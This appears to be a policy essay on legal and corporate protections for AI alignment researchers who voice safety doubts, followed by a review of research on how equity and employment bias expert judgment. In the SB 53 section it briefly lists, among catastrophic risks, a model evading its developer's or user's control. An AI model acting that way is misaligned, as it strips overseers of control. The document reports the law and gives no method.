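On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked developers to make it safer for staff to object. Eleven of them came from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The only current employee of either company who gave his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who was then still bound by his secret agreement with Anthropic.

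The signers wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from taking their worries to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. Whistleblower laws gave them little help, because those laws focus on illegal acts and no law yet covered many of the dangers they had in mind. They asked developers to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
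2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Under the third principle, a researcher could write that she doesn't think alignment is solved and explain why using public information. Under the fourth, she could also publish the confidential test results behind her view, though the signers accepted that she should first try an adequate anonymous channel if one existed.

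In December 2026 the law gives researchers parts of the first two principles and very little of the other two.

### American limits on gag clauses

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. They rely on a patchwork of state laws, court decisions and federal rules for particular subjects.

Since 2011, a federal rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has forbidden anyone to impede a person from telling the agency about a possible breach of securities law. This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

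In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke SEC whistleblower rules. They alleged that the company had made staff give up their right to the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips and get its consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit agreements.

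The SEC rarely reveals what it does with a complaint. Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, it would have confirmed only a narrow right, because securities law applies to a doubt about alignment only if a company has misled investors about it.

Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, its researchers are more likely to be protected by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. If Anthropic's executives told investors that alignment was solved while privately believing otherwise, a researcher could report them under this law. If they sincerely believed it, the researcher would have a much weaker case, because securities law is lenient towards honest opinions.

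Labour law also restricts gag clauses, because the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions. The act excludes supervisors, and so some senior researchers. In 2023 the board that enforces it ruled, in a case about a Michigan hospital, that an employer could break the law merely by offering a severance agreement with a broad ban on criticism. The board's view of such clauses tends to change with its membership, and in 2020 it was much more tolerant of them.

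The National Labor Relations Act gives less protection to employees who criticise their company's products than to those who criticise their working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, handed out leaflets attacking the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. A researcher who publicly attacked her employer's safety tests might lose her case on the same grounds unless she could connect her criticism to her working conditions.

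California has gone further in restricting non-disparagement agreements. Since 2022, employers there may not use them to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Employers must also give departing staff at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement that limits such disclosures. Five business days are usually a week, so this rule would hardly have helped the people OpenAI gave seven days in 2024. The law also lets employers ban criticism of a safety test that is inadequate but legal.

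### What SB 53 adds in California

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal to the government or to someone with authority inside the company. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) extends this protection to reports of some dangers that are not illegal.

The extension applies to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Alignment researchers probably qualify. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that most employees whose work relates to safety are likely to be covered, but that a court could read the definition more narrowly. The definition does not mention former employees. Contractors were removed from it as the bill went through the legislature, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis,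 although developers often hire contractors to test how their models can go wrong.

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" if it results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

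- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property, so an incident would not meet the threshold just because it cut the developer's valuation by $1 billion.

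A researcher may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate. LawAI warns that "federal authority" might not include members of Congress. The law does not expressly protect her if she tells the public, even when the danger is imminent.

The most useful part of SB 53 may be its rule about proof, because employers control most of the evidence about their own motives, which makes it hard for employees to win disputes over why they were fired. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

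Under SB 53, a researcher who loses her job after making a protected report only has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. It would struggle to prove this if, for example, it said it dismissed her for breaking an internal rule that nine colleagues had broken and kept their jobs. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether her treatment would frighten other staff.

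The state can fine a developer only up to $10,000 for retaliation, according to LawAI, whereas a researcher with $6 million in unvested shares could lose 600 times as much. A lawsuit could cost the developer more than the fine, because the researcher could claim damages and the court could order the developer to pay her legal fees.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and show reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses. This is close to the letter's second principle, but it includes no independent organisation. The anonymity may also be weak, because only a few people may know about a flaw in one test, and the law does not explicitly bar a company from trying to work out which of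 them reported it.

In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as having trained a model with enough computing power for SB 53 to apply. Developers have trained much larger models since, so the law almost certainly applies to more of them now.

Jacob Hilton, who signed the 2024 letter, told TIME that SB 53 was "an important step forward" but left out harms below the catastrophic threshold.

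### Protection in Europe and Britain

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53. It protects employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

The directive also protects a researcher who goes public after reporting a breach to the authorities, if they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent danger to the public, or that the authorities would be unlikely to deal with the breach. These protections come closer to the letter's fourth principle than any American law discussed here.

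The EU Whistleblower Directive protects a researcher only if she is reporting a breach of EU law. The AI Act makes this condition easier to meet, because it requires developers of the most capable models to test them with up-to-date methods, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A researcher who thinks a test for deception is badly out of date could argue that her employer is breaking the law. But the directive does little for most alignment researchers, because they work in California or London.

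Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 matters for the Google DeepMind staff in London whose contracts ban criticism for life. It voids any part of an agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure. Workers can report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if nobody has broken the law, and the Act sets no minimum number of deaths. They can sometimes go to the press, but the conditions are stricter than for going to their employer or a regulator.

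The word "likely" may exclude many doubts about alignment. In a case about legal obligations, a British appeal tribunal read it as "more probable than not". If courts read it the same way in cases about danger, a researcher who thought a safety argument had a 30% chance of being wrong would not qualify for protection, no matter how many lives depended on the argument.

### The bill before Congress

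Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would cover reports of breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to involve 50 casualties to qualify.

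OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act to SB 53 because it would protect more people and a wider range of disclosures, while still respecting employers' legitimate interests. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support most of the bill but identify two gaps. It might not protect outside evaluators whom a developer hires to test its models, or employees who report a breach of state AI law. The second gap matters because the United States has few federal AI rules.

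Grassley argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage people from coming forward. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the responsible committee in support of the bill. But in July 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the bill in committee, with no hearings on record.

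There is little sign that the bill has moved since. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The bill will expire if it has not passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Their prospects may improve. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the industry coalition Chamber of Progress hopes consumer protection will get more attention once Democrats take over the majority.

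### Reporting a violation and stating a doubt

California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee who reasonably believes that her employer has done so can report it to the attorney general. If a developer announces that it has solved alignment and one of its researchers disagrees, her protection depends partly on why she thinks the announcement is false.

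If a researcher has seen emails in which executives admit that a company claim is untrue, she can report a violation of SB 53's ban on false statements. But the ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added this exemption while narrowing the bill, according to the California State Assembly. If she thinks her colleagues looked carefully at the evidence and sincerely drew the wrong conclusion, she has no violation to report under this provision.

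The exemption would not apply if executives sincerely believed the claim but had ignored test results that plainly contradicted it, because their belief would be unreasonable. A researcher who knew about the results might have a good case, but she would need a lawyer to assess it.

The table sets out how her position would probably vary with what she reports. The European column assumes that EU law covers her job.

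| What she believes | Reporting it to California's attorney general | Reporting it to an EU authority |
|---|---|---|
| The company hid a serious incident that it had to report | The law protects her | The law protects her |
| A new model could help people build a biological weapon, and its safeguards don't work | The law protects her if her job involves such risks | The law probably protects her |
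| The company's test for deception misses half the cases | She must connect it to a specific danger or a breach | She can argue that the testing breaches the AI Act |
| Nobody knows whether today's methods will work on much more capable models | The law probably doesn't protect her | The law probably doesn't protect her |

The belief in the last row bears most directly on whether alignment is solved. It describes a gap in scientific knowledge, with no wrongdoer and no particular incident to prevent. California's SB 53 would not expressly protect even the researcher in the first row if she took her evidence to a newspaper.

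Legislators have some reason to protect employees who allege that a company hid an incident but not those who doubt a research programme. An official can investigate the allegation and a court can decide whether it is true, but neither can easily settle whether the programme will succeed. A law that protected every employee who expressed a pessimistic opinion might also make it hard to dismiss anyone who had once expressed one.

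The public needs to hear researchers' doubts well before anyone can prove a specific danger. A researcher who waits until she can describe how a model will kill more than 50 people in a single incident may speak too late.

### Telling outside experts

An outside safety organisation could judge a technical doubt better than most government offices. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 after they had dealt with such organisations, which raised the question of whether the law protects people who confide in these organisations.

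In a post that Nolan quotes at length, Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that California protects employees who disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not to private groups or the press. Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety groups, and added that they "probably shouldn't be" protected. Bullock does not oppose whistleblowing in general, and co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

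Bullock's post gave no reasons for this view, but some are easy to think of. A government agency is legally required to protect what it receives, whereas a private group may have weak security, a political campaign to run or friends at a competitor. If the law protected disclosures to any group that described itself as working on AI safety, employees could choose which group to tell, and a developer could never be sure where its secrets had gone.

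Officials may be unable to do much with a report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law, and that the state's agencies need access to more expertise. An organisation like METR could examine a claim about a faulty test within days. This is presumably why the signers of the 2024 letter asked for a channel to an independent organisation as well as to regulators.

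A law could protect disclosures to a short list of approved organisations that had agreed to keep secrets. Lau and colleagues report that California created a framework for certifying independent AI evaluators in September 2026. The state may therefore soon have the start of such a list. But the certification law is not a whistleblower law, and a developer can still decide which staff may talk to an evaluator and about what.

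For now, politicians can only ask companies to treat whistleblowers well. In late October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They also asked why the information the three researchers shared was grounds for dismissal.

The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, so wider protection might not have changed the outcome of their case, though it could reassure their successors. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cites the dismissals to argue that voluntary oversight lets a developer share only what it wants. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living and so has a stake in that argument too, but the law does largely let developers decide what to share.

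### What the developers promise

A company can choose to protect researchers who voice doubts that the law does not cover. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the controversy over its exit agreements. Staff can take concerns to managers, the legal team or an anonymous hotline, and may go to government agencies without asking the company first. OpenAI also promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith.

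Anthropic's main promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version, the company promised to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and to protect them from retaliation. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing the clause's existence. The promise about non-disparagement is close to the letter's first principle, and it covers general doubts about alignment as well as violations.

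Anthropic's reporting channel is better suited to complaints about broken rules than to disagreements over judgment. The Responsible Scaling Officer helps approve the company's risk reports, so a researcher who thinks a report is too optimistic would be complaining to someone who helped approve it. Complaints about the officer's own conduct can go to the board, but approving a report that a colleague finds unconvincing is unlikely to count as misconduct.

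Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation, but the contracts of some London staff include a lifelong ban on criticism.

Outside raters have assessed these policies mainly as part of broader reviews. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded seven developers in its July 2025 AI Safety Index. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. The institute noted that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so after the press exposed its exit agreements.

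Those grades cover topics from safety tests to company structure, and they predate the disputes of 2026. Raters who read a policy also can't see how managers apply it. OpenAI had the most open policy of the seven, but fifteen months after the index appeared, the company was defending itself against claims that it had fired whistleblowers. OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Whether or not that is true, a company that promises to protect people who raise concerns can still fire a researcher if it decides that she broke a different rule in raising them.

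None of the three companies has adopted the letter's fourth principle and promised to tolerate the publication of confidential information when other channels fail.

### The developers' case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to refuse that. A researcher who wants to prove that a model's safeguards are weak may need to show how to get past them, and criminals could use the same demonstration. Details of how a company stores its models could help someone steal them. The researcher may not be able to judge these dangers herself, because she is not necessarily an expert in computer security or biological weapons.

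Trade secrets are also a concern, because companies spend enormous sums discovering which training methods work, and a competitor could learn a great deal from a single internal report. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that, while SB 53 was being drafted, AI companies warned legislators about the harm insiders could do by revealing such information. An advocate who worked on the bill told the newspaper that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies.

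The third argument is that a team may make better decisions if its members can argue honestly in private. A researcher might write to her colleagues that she sees a 20% chance of a new safety method failing badly. If she expected the message to appear in a newspaper, she might leave out the number or not write at all, and the people deciding whether to release the model wouldn't see her estimate.

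The 2024 letter accepts much of this. It says staff should protect trade secrets and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and it asks for freedom to publish such information only as a last resort.

These arguments justify keeping test results, training methods and internal messages secret. They are a much weaker reason to stop a researcher from saying she doesn't believe alignment is solved, because that gives a thief or a competitor almost nothing to use. Some remarks are exceptions, such as one that reveals an unannounced model, and a listed company also has to be careful about how it releases information that could move its share price. But a developer could ask its staff to avoid those disclosures and still let them disagree with it in public.

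## Do pay and employment change expert judgment in other professions?

A law can protect a researcher who voices a doubt, and a company can release her from a non-disparagement agreement, but neither helps if her job has already made the doubt seem unreasonable to her. Psychologists have tested for this effect by randomly assigning people a stake in a question and comparing their answers. Economists have used records of corporate frauds to study who spoke up and what happened to them.

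The participants in these studies were mostly students, auditors and employees of large companies. None of the studies examined alignment researchers, so the relevance of the findings depends on how similar alignment researchers' situations are to those studied.

### Predicting a judge's award

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before they negotiated, each privately predicted how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus, so the students had no reason to skew them.

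When students in a mock lawsuit knew their side before they read the case file, those on the motorcyclist's side predicted awards that averaged about $18,600 more than those predicted by students on the driver's side. When they learned their side after reading the file, the gap shrank to about $6,900, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this work, concludes that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, in which people who already have a side notice the facts that help it and find reasons to dismiss the rest.

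A researcher at an AI developer resembles the students who learned their side first, since she joins the company before she sees most of the evidence about its models. Many alignment researchers know a lot about cognitive bias, but that may not protect them from it. Warning the students about the bias did little to reduce it, because they expected their opponents to be the biased ones. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better.

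The students held their roles only briefly and had little money at stake. But Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a study of teachers' unions and school boards negotiating actual wages in Pennsylvania, which found a similar bias in what each side considered fair.

### Valuing a company for a client

Auditors are supposed to be neutral, unlike people taking sides in a lawsuit. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they were working for an outside investor. Nine later withdrew their answers. Among the other 130, those told to imagine working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those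 told to imagine working for the investor.

That is about one extra approval in every twelve decisions. A real client might have had more influence, because these auditors stood to gain nothing by pleasing an imaginary one. They also had reason to be on guard, because the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. However, when the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it could plausibly have arisen by chance.

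Moore and colleagues then tested whether people could drop the bias when they were paid to be accurate. They put 112 people, most of them young adults, into groups of four made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same file about a company for sale. The agents advised their clients and then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued it at $14 million, and an agent whose estimate came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

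The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They probably believed their own estimates, because they would have lost money by misleading the experimenters. They realised their role might have influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the professors'.

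An alignment researcher's sincere assurance that her shares don't affect her judgment is therefore weak evidence. Professionals may also be poor judges of the rules meant to restrain them. Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which doctors and financial planners showed a motivated bias when assessing conflict-of-interest rules in their own field.

The type of pay made no significant difference to the agents' private estimates. Some received a flat fee, some received a share of their client's gains and some could hope for future business. Those on a flat fee favoured their client even though they had no financial reason to. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a flat fee and the two sides' private estimates still differed by more than $5 million.

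If alignment researchers are like these agents, a researcher who sold all her shares might keep much of her bias while she stayed on the team.

These results are a poor guide to the effect of large sums, though, and someone with $10 million in equity may well respond to it. An agent with a share of the seller's gains earned 50 cents for every extra million dollars on the price, so raising it from $14 million to $18 million would have earned the agent $2. There were also only nine or ten agents for each combination of role and pay, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

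The experiments lasted only an hour or so, a small fraction of a career. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) offer a theory of the longer process, which they call moral seduction. They developed it after a series of American accounting scandals to explain why professionals often don't realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. The process it describes closely resembles the gradual change in belief that might affect a researcher after five years at a developer, but the theory doesn't establish how often this happens.

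### Stock options and silence

Equity may also lead a researcher to keep quiet about doubts she still has. The closest evidence on whether it does comes from companies accused of falsifying their accounts. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, and how many stock options these companies had given to ordinary employees.

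According to Posner (2016), companies that were misreporting granted ordinary staff options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at other companies. The figure fell to 1.67% after the misreporting came to light. Companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted 1.37% during the misreporting, compared with 2.44% at those where nobody did.

One would expect this pattern if options kept employees quiet. Columbia Business School, where Rajgopal works, drew that conclusion in a press release, *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (Athens CEO, 2016), which stated that companies often give ordinary employees options to discourage them from reporting violations. The researchers were more careful in the paper, calling their evidence "circumstantial" (quoted in Posner) because they could not observe why anyone spoke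 or kept quiet. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agreed and also found the evidence "puzzling in several respects".

There are innocent explanations too. A company that exaggerates its profits looks like it is growing fast, and fast-growing companies often pay in options and attract optimistic staff, who may never suspect anything. Handing out options across a whole workforce would also be an odd plan if only a few people in the finance department knew about the fraud.

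If options do keep people quiet, one reason may be that exposing fraud can lower the share price. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that a company's shares fell by an average of about 20% in the two days around the exposure of a fraud. A fall of that size would cost a researcher with $10 million in shares $2 million on paper. Reporting anonymously might save her job but would not prevent this loss.

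A published doubt about one test for deception would hardly move the company's share price, so the evidence on options has little bearing on ordinary scientific disagreement. It is more relevant to a researcher who has found something investors would consider a scandal, such as proof that executives lied about alignment.

The terms of the equity may matter as well as the amount. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson ran an experiment with 211 people on whether they would report a fraud, varying whether their stock options were close to vesting and whether the options were currently worth anything. When vesting was near, people were more willing to report if their options had value, but when it was far off, they were more willing if their options were worthless.

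That result suggests that valuable equity vesting several years from now would discourage a researcher from speaking. However, the paper was still undergoing substantial revision, and it measured only what people said they would do. Half of the participants who owned stock options in real life said they would sell their stock if they could after discovering a fraud. Their willingness to admit this, even though such a sale would be illegal, suggests they answered candidly.

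Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, compared managers who held restricted stock, which they could not freely sell, with managers who held unrestricted stock. Restricted stock made managers more likely to report wrongdoing when a large reward was available, but it could undermine reporting when there was none. The second result is the relevant one for most doubts about alignment, because nobody pays researchers a reward for saying that a scientific problem remains unsolved.

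### Who exposes fraud

Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first exposed it. Among the frauds the companies had not revealed themselves, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Auditors exposed 10% and the SEC 7%.

Employees were the largest single source of warnings about their companies because they came across the evidence in their ordinary work, whereas most outsiders had to look for it. This is a good reason to listen to alignment researchers who work for developers.

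Of these employees, 82% of those whose names became public (about 14 of 17) said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly as a result. The figure relies on their own accounts, and people who have fallen out with an employer may exaggerate. But it also leaves out anyone who kept quiet because they expected even worse treatment.

Auditors had little incentive to expose a client. Half of those who did lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client committed a fraud that someone else exposed. Auditors who exposed a fraud did not noticeably gain other clients. Among journalists who broke a fraud story, 18% were promoted within a year, compared with 10% of colleagues in similar jobs, although the first group had only 17 people. An outside organisation that tests a developer's models at the developer's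 invitation is in a position more like the auditor's than the journalist's.

Financial rewards appear to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Someone who exposes a fraud against the American government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such frauds are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues checked whether rewards had simply encouraged baseless lawsuits, and found that these were less common in health care than elsewhere.

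They found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. Their data ended only two years after the law passed, so the protections may have helped later. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will speak up once the law protects them.

Conscience also matters. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, took a random sample of well-known whistleblowers whose cases ranged from 1978 to 2020. At least 87% appeared to have acted partly for moral reasons, while only 27% had a financial motive. At least a third seemed to hold a grudge, which doesn't make them wrong. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. (Beri and Baker give ranges because the facts of some cases are unclear.)

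The sample favours famous cases and includes only people who came forward and whose reports had some effect, so it can't show how many people with equally strong consciences kept quiet. Alignment researchers who chose their field out of concern for humanity may be more willing than most employees to speak out, as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon were, but 30 famous cases can't establish that.

Beri and Baker also report that at least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing, whereas a researcher with a moderate doubt about a safety argument knows nothing so definite.

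### Declaring the conflict

A researcher can tell her audience that she owns shares in the company, as scientific journals often require. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether such disclosure helps. In the experiment, estimators guessed the value of the coins in a jar and earned more for accurate guesses. Each got advice from someone who knew more about the jar. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and the experimenters told only some estimators about this.

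When the estimators knew about the advisers' conflict of interest, the advisers exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough. Cain and colleagues suggest that an adviser may feel entitled to mislead someone who has had fair warning, or may exaggerate because she expects the listener to discount her advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) explored both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

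Misleading numbers are hard to ignore. In an experiment from Cain's doctoral dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as how many people lived in the United States (then 281 million). Before answering, they saw a suggested figure that was either 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students also read a warning that the suggestions came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

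Later researchers have found conditions under which disclosure works better. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three such studies. In the first, disclosure reduced bias when listeners could see how good the earlier advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. In the second, it reduced bias when listeners could punish bad advice. The third suggested that disclosure helps in professions with a strong norm of putting clients first, such as medicine.

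Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying, because some advisers knew that the true value lay within a narrow range and recommended a figure outside it. Real advisers can usually give a plausible reason for their advice and often believe it themselves. Cain helped run the original experiments and so has an interest in defending them, but the objection is especially strong for alignment. The experimenters could count the coins in the jar, whereas a claim that alignment is solved may go untested until much more capable systems exist.

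In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse even when advisers have a reputation to protect. They also thought mandatory disclosure might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Researchers should still declare their shares. The public already knows who employs them, so a declaration mainly adds the size of the stake, which is useful to know. But a reader who sees the declaration and feels sceptical may assume that she has corrected for the bias. Disclosure can also put pressure on listeners to follow advice. In experiments that Cain and Banker describe, people felt obliged to do so because rejecting the advice would have looked like an accusation. An official who meets a developer's researchers every month might feel the same way.

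### Boeing engineers who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, authorises some Boeing employees to check the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays these employees, but in this work they are supposed to represent the regulator. The FAA relies on them because they know the product best and it would struggle to hire enough people to replace them. Outsiders rely on alignment researchers at AI developers for much the same reason.

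Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software acting on false readings from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, published in September 2020, cited an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, when the FAA was still certifying the MAX. Of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA and responded to the survey, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

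The survey doesn't show that 39% of them approved something unsafe, since some may have felt the pressure and resisted it. It had no comparison group of engineers who worked directly for the FAA, and it can't separate the effect of pay from the effects of deadlines, managers and loyalty to colleagues. Yet these employees had a formal duty to the regulator, which most alignment researchers don't have when they draft a risk report.

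The committee's evidence also shows that some Boeing employees came close to identifying the fatal flaw years before the first crash. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the simulator result, and it kept the design that relied on one sensor.

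### How far this applies to alignment researchers

The bias that comes from taking a side probably affects alignment researchers too. It appeared in students within an hour and in experienced auditors who were on their guard. It should be strongest where the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in alignment. Researchers also belong to their teams for years and care much more about them than the agents in the experiments cared about clients they had just met.

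An alignment researcher's side is less obvious. Many see their job as finding faults in their company's models, and some work full time on trying to make a model misbehave. If people drift towards the conclusion that their role favours, these researchers might become too pessimistic. The field also exists because alignment is unsolved, so a researcher who announced a solution might put herself out of work. These pressures could offset some of the pull towards the company's view, but none of the experiments tested people with two opposing roles.

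The experiments give good reason to discount what employees say but not to ignore it, because a biased judgment can still contain a lot of information. The auditors who imagined working for the company still rejected its accounts 71% of the time. The agents' private estimates were too high or too low by roughly a quarter to a third, which is a serious error for someone buying a company but much better than a random guess.

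The evidence on speech is harder to apply to alignment researchers. Fraud is illegal, and exposing it can cut a company's value by a fifth and sometimes earns the whistleblower a large reward. Usually none of this applies to a doubt about alignment. The high rate of retaliation against people who expose fraud may therefore overstate the risk to a researcher who disagrees with a colleague's method. It is probably a better guide to the risk for a researcher who accuses her employer of deceiving the public.

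The most direct test would be to survey alignment researchers and compare their answers by employer, but a simple comparison could not isolate the effect of pay. For example, in the early count of signatures on July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement, Anthropic's staff were about five times as likely to have signed as Google's, even though Anthropic's employees generally have much more of their wealth tied to a single AI company. Anthropic may have hired people who were already worried, or its employees may have seen more alarming evidence. They also knew that their chief executive had signed. A gap between developers' staff and university researchers would be just as hard to interpret.

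A better test might compare researchers whose equity gained different amounts by luck. If one researcher received $1.2 million in Anthropic equity at the 2025 valuation, and another received the same amount at the June 2026 valuation, their grants would have been worth almost $10 million and about $1.9 million, respectively, when the company went public. The two might do the same job and study the same models. If researchers with the earlier grants were consistently more confident about alignment, their greater wealth would be a plausible reason, but so would their longer time at the company. None of the studies described here makes this comparison, so none measures how equity affects alignment researchers' beliefs.

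## How much should an employee's judgment change an outsider's mind?

Nobody has measured how far equity biases alignment researchers. An outsider who hears one of them call alignment solved therefore has to guess how likely the researcher would be to say so if it weren't. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, lets her work out what follows from her guess:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

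The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If people would say something equally often whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1 and hearing them say it should not change anyone's mind.

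The probabilities in the three worked examples below are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple. Anyone who finds them implausible can substitute others.

### Endorsement and doubt

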